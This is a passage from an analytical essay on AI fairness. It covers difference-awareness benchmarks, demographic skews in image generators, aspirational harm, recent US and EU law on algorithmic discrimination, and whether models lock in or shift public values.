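
Across both generators, diversity instructions reduced factual accuracy by 11% on average. Some of the errors in the table probably come from the classifier, which has to guess race from a generated face, but the same classifier judged all three sets of pictures. The last row shows that much of the conflict was avoidable. When the system first looked up who had been present, its pictures were more accurate than those it drew with no instruction. But retrieval can't help with the football players, because there is nothing to look up.

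### Questions of fact and questions of value

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) divides tests of fairness into three kinds, which can also be used to sort requests to a model. The paper uses "difference awareness" to mean a model's ability to treat groups differently where that is appropriate. Descriptive questions are about the world as it is, such as whether the American military draft applies to women. Normative questions are about how the world should be, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts. Correlation tasks don't specify which world is meant. A model completing the sentence "The woman worked as" could follow employment statistics or an ideal, and so could a model asked for a picture of a chief executive.

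Wang and colleagues found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded models for treating groups identically. They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 questions, four descriptive and four normative. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set's questions, but not in the other half. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b had nearly perfect scores on two popular older benchmarks but seldom scored above 75% on the new ones.

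Instructions to be unbiased usually made the models worse at recognising differences, even on matters of fact. When a model was told to be fair, its correct answer that women were over-represented in an occupation would change to an answer that neither sex was. This is the same error in text that Gemini made in its images of soldiers. People who want models to forecast the world as it is should object to it, and so should people who want to change the world, because a model can't help to close a gap if its answers state that none exists.

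Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the normative questions are harder to grade, because the answer key is based on their own values, which other people may not share. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on these questions, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. One set of questions is about affirmative action. For example, the correct answers in this set favor extra effort to recruit Black Americans as university teachers, but no special effort for either group among sewing machine operators. The third row of the table below shows results for a method in which the model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

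| Instruction to GPT-5.6 Luna | Correct when the key favours one group | Correct when the key favours neither |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 44% |
| Remove bias from the answer (average of three versions) | 25% | 91% |
| First decide whether group membership matters | 90% | 14% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the first column, where their method does best. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but often fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. Judging by the second column, though, the method made the model favour one group almost every time on these questions. Each instruction mostly moved the model from one policy to another without teaching it to distinguish the two kinds of occupation reliably. Someone who opposes all affirmative action would reject the answer key and count many of the failures in the second row as successes.

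Small changes in wording can have similar effects. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3.2, scored from 1.5% to 44% for difference awareness on one set of questions, depending on which of 22 prompts introduced them. A developer who writes a hidden instruction for a chatbot may therefore unintentionally choose its position on affirmative action.

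### How image generators now picture people

Gemini can draw people again, but its defaults are still far from neutral. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 to generate 1,600 pictures each from phrases such as "a person" and "someone". A classifier labelled 94% of Gemini's people as women and 71% of GPT Image's as men. GPT Image's results also varied with the wording, from 99% men for "a human being" to 72% women for "someone".

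The classifier labelled more than 96% of the people as white. This may be too high, because most of Gemini's pictures of "a person" had medium skin tones, although make-up and lighting also affect measured skin tone. But the pictures would resemble the world's population only if the classifier were wrong about most of them.

Other recent tests compare generated pictures with official statistics. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) analysed 8,000 pictures of people at work, made by four generations of Stable Diffusion. Women's share of the pictures was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the real workforce, and newer versions were not reliably closer to it. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used prompts based on categories such as surnames, places and occupations, whose racial make-up is known from the US census. Google's Imagen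 4 Fast showed far too many white people, and it showed too few Black people for every prompt where their true share was above 5%.

These generators often show fewer women than the workforce includes, so an accurate picture would often be a step towards equality. People who disagree about whether models should be aspirational could agree on that.

### Futures that a system leaves out

A picture of the future cannot be checked against a record. In *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, Fazelpour and Magnani (2025) asked DALL-E for pictures of Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040. Iranian schoolgirls had recently joined mass protests against compulsory hijab. The pictures the paper shows add drones, holographic tablets and energy-saving buildings but leave the social rules unchanged, with the girls still wearing hijabs. The system had expanded the short request into a longer description,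 which in one case gave the hijabs interactive displays.

Fazelpour and Magnani present this as an informal test, and a few pictures can't show how often it happens. They use it to illustrate what they call aspirational harm. An aspirational affordance is the way a shared image, story or concept makes some futures easier or harder to imagine and pursue. The harm occurs when AI systems distort or reduce these shared resources, leaving people less able to imagine futures that matter to them.

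This can happen even if every picture is accurate and respectful. A system that keeps showing women as nurturing offers few other ideas of what a woman might become, even though it may be statistically right and neither insults women nor denies them a job. Deliberately hopeful pictures can have the same fault. A careers adviser that encourages girls to study engineering might always present the same kind of heroine, who is resilient and thrives among men. A girl who doesn't recognise herself in that heroine might conclude that engineering is not for her.

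Novels and advertisements have always shaped ambitions, but Fazelpour and Magnani think AI deserves special attention because much of its influence happens in private, personalised conversations that nobody else can criticise, writers, designers and advertisers also use it, and a few companies control the main systems. An odd default in a leading model may appear everywhere, unlike an odd ideal in one film, which competes with those in thousands of others.

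The argument is more convincing about a possible harm than an actual one. Fazelpour and Magnani accept that the effect of a picture depends on who sees it, and an Iranian protester is unlikely to forget her aims because of a picture from DALL-E. The argument still weakens the case for letting a developer choose one better future for everyone, because even a generous choice leaves out other futures. When asked to depict the future, a system could offer several different pictures or ask what the user expects to change. Google Translate similarly offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify the doctor's sex.

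### American law after the retreat from disparate impact

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, which dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an American employer can break the law without intending to discriminate if it uses a neutral rule that disproportionately excludes one group and is not justified by the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that it also applies to housing. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a group's selection rate as a warning sign of disparate impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The bank's acceptance rate for B, 25%, is a third of its 75% rate for A, so it would fall below that threshold if these were hiring rates. An employer can defend its rule as necessary for the business, but can still lose if it refused an equally good method with a smaller gap.

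In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He argued in the order that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. That danger is real, since an employer's safest defence against a complaint about disparities is to have numbers that show none. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began removing such claims from its lending rules in November 2025, and a month later the Justice Department dropped the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

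A president cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact cases under the 1991 law, and states can enforce their own laws. A further order in December 2025 challenged some of those state laws. It criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the ground that the law might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That complaint could be fair if a law required firms to alter their forecasts, but it doesn't apply to a law that firms could satisfy by changing their decision rules or finding better data.

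The courts have moved in a similar direction on deliberate remedies. In *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, Xiang (2024) describes two theories of discrimination law. One forbids classifying people by race, and the other aims to dismantle the effects of past subordination. The Supreme Court has increasingly adopted the first. For decades it let universities consider race as one factor among many, as long as they used no quotas or points. An admissions officer could apply such a preference without stating how much it counted, but an algorithm has to give it a numerical weight. The 2023 ruling against Harvard ended most of the unquantified use of race too.

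Xiang, who leads work on AI ethics at Sony, thinks this puts developers in a difficult position. They usually need data on race to tell whether a model is biased, but privacy law discourages them from collecting it. If they find a bias and use race to correct it, they may face a discrimination claim from people the correction disadvantages. The retreat from disparate impact has reduced the risk of leaving a bias in place but not the risk of correcting it, so federal policy now favours a single threshold applied to an unaltered forecast. That policy is still a choice about which future to accept, though it has some legitimacy because elected officials and judges made it.

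### A federal definition of neutrality

In July 2025 Trump also issued an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites the altered popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid.

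In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Suppliers must provide documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

The order and the research on difference awareness largely agree on questions of fact. A model fails by both standards if it denies a real difference between groups because someone told it to be fair. They disagree on questions of value. The order's supporters consider a model neutral if it recommends no special effort for any group, but Wang and colleagues think such a model favours one side, because leaving a gap alone is also a policy. The order's most useful provision may be the exception for judgements that users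 can see, since critics could have objected much earlier if Google had published its policy on football players. A government may set conditions for what it buys, but companies often sell much the same model to everyone, so one administration's idea of neutrality could influence answers far outside the government.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public services. Their developers must check the training data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's output influences its future input, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into it, the kind of loop that critics of the AMS model feared. The Act also lets developers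 process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which eases one half of Xiang's dilemma.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also does not set a future for models to aim at. It leaves existing equality law to determine which differences are illegal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell think that law requires institutions to undo past disadvantage, but lawyers disagree about how far it does.

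### Present values, better values or none

Even a legitimate authority must decide how far to trust the values of its own time. Dryden's policy at Prudential offended few of the white Americans who held power in 1881. A model trained then to follow prevailing opinion would have helped carry it out.

*ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, treats the choice of future as a technical problem. The researchers trained 18 language models on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, so that each model reflects the outlook of its period. They then set three tasks for AI training methods: keeping up with values as they change, predicting how they will change next, and accounting for the influence that AI and people have on each other's values. The second task comes closest to aspirational prediction. Suppose 40% of one generation and 55% of the next accept some claim to equal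 treatment. A model that follows present values would use 55%, while a simple extrapolation would add another 15 points and use 70%.

Extrapolation might have helped an AI system in 1800 anticipate the abolition of slavery, but it can fail badly over shorter periods, as the life insurance dispute shows. Metropolitan changed direction on Black customers' terms three times between 1881 and 1907, so someone who extrapolated from the latest change would have been wrong about the next one each time. A longer record would help only if moral change has a steady direction. Even an accurate forecast of what people will believe in 2100 would not show that they will be right, and people who call the change "progress" are already judging it by their own values. Historical trends are therefore a better reason to keep a model's values open to revision than to build in the values predicted for the next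 century.

Others would prefer models to stay neutral. A chatbot can often do this by setting out several positions, as a translation tool can offer two pronouns, but a bank has to either grant a loan or refuse it. Critics of neutrality rightly add that copying the past is also a choice, and supporters of fair-world training say the same of a bank that makes no correction. But a forecast of moral progress has the same weakness as a fair-world score, because no later outcome can prove it wrong the way defaults can disprove a forecast of repayment.

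### Do models freeze what people believe?

The case for aspirational models is stronger if ordinary ones keep society from changing. Suppose that 60% of people hold some view and 40% reject it. If a popular model always gives the majority's answer, and a tenth of the remaining dissenters adopt it each year, dissent will fall to 36% after one year and about 14% after ten. If each new model learns from what people then write, its data will not show how much dissent has been lost. A model that presented both views in proportion to their support would not cause this decline.

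There is some evidence that models narrow the range of ideas. Fazelpour and Magnani cite studies in which AI suggestions pushed people's writing towards Western styles, and others in which AI helped individuals have more ideas but made different people's ideas more alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues analysed real conversations with ChatGPT and found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions were released. These drops fit the theory, but the people using ChatGPT and their reasons for using it may have changed at the same time.

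Other evidence suggests that models can change beliefs as well as preserve them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. In experiments that Fazelpour and Magnani cite, a writing assistant with a built-in opinion could shift its users' views on social issues, often without their noticing. Models also don't simply repeat the past. One company's model nearly always makes a "person" a woman, while another's usually makes a "person" a man, and no historical record explains the difference.

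These findings weakly support the claim that models keep beliefs from changing, and more strongly support the claim that models can push many people in the same direction. That direction may be backwards, forwards or arbitrary, and the developer can change it with the next version. With an aspirational model, the developer would still have this power and would have a more ambitious use for it. The people subject to it would therefore have more reason to demand that the developer publish the aim and that someone outside the company be able to reject it.
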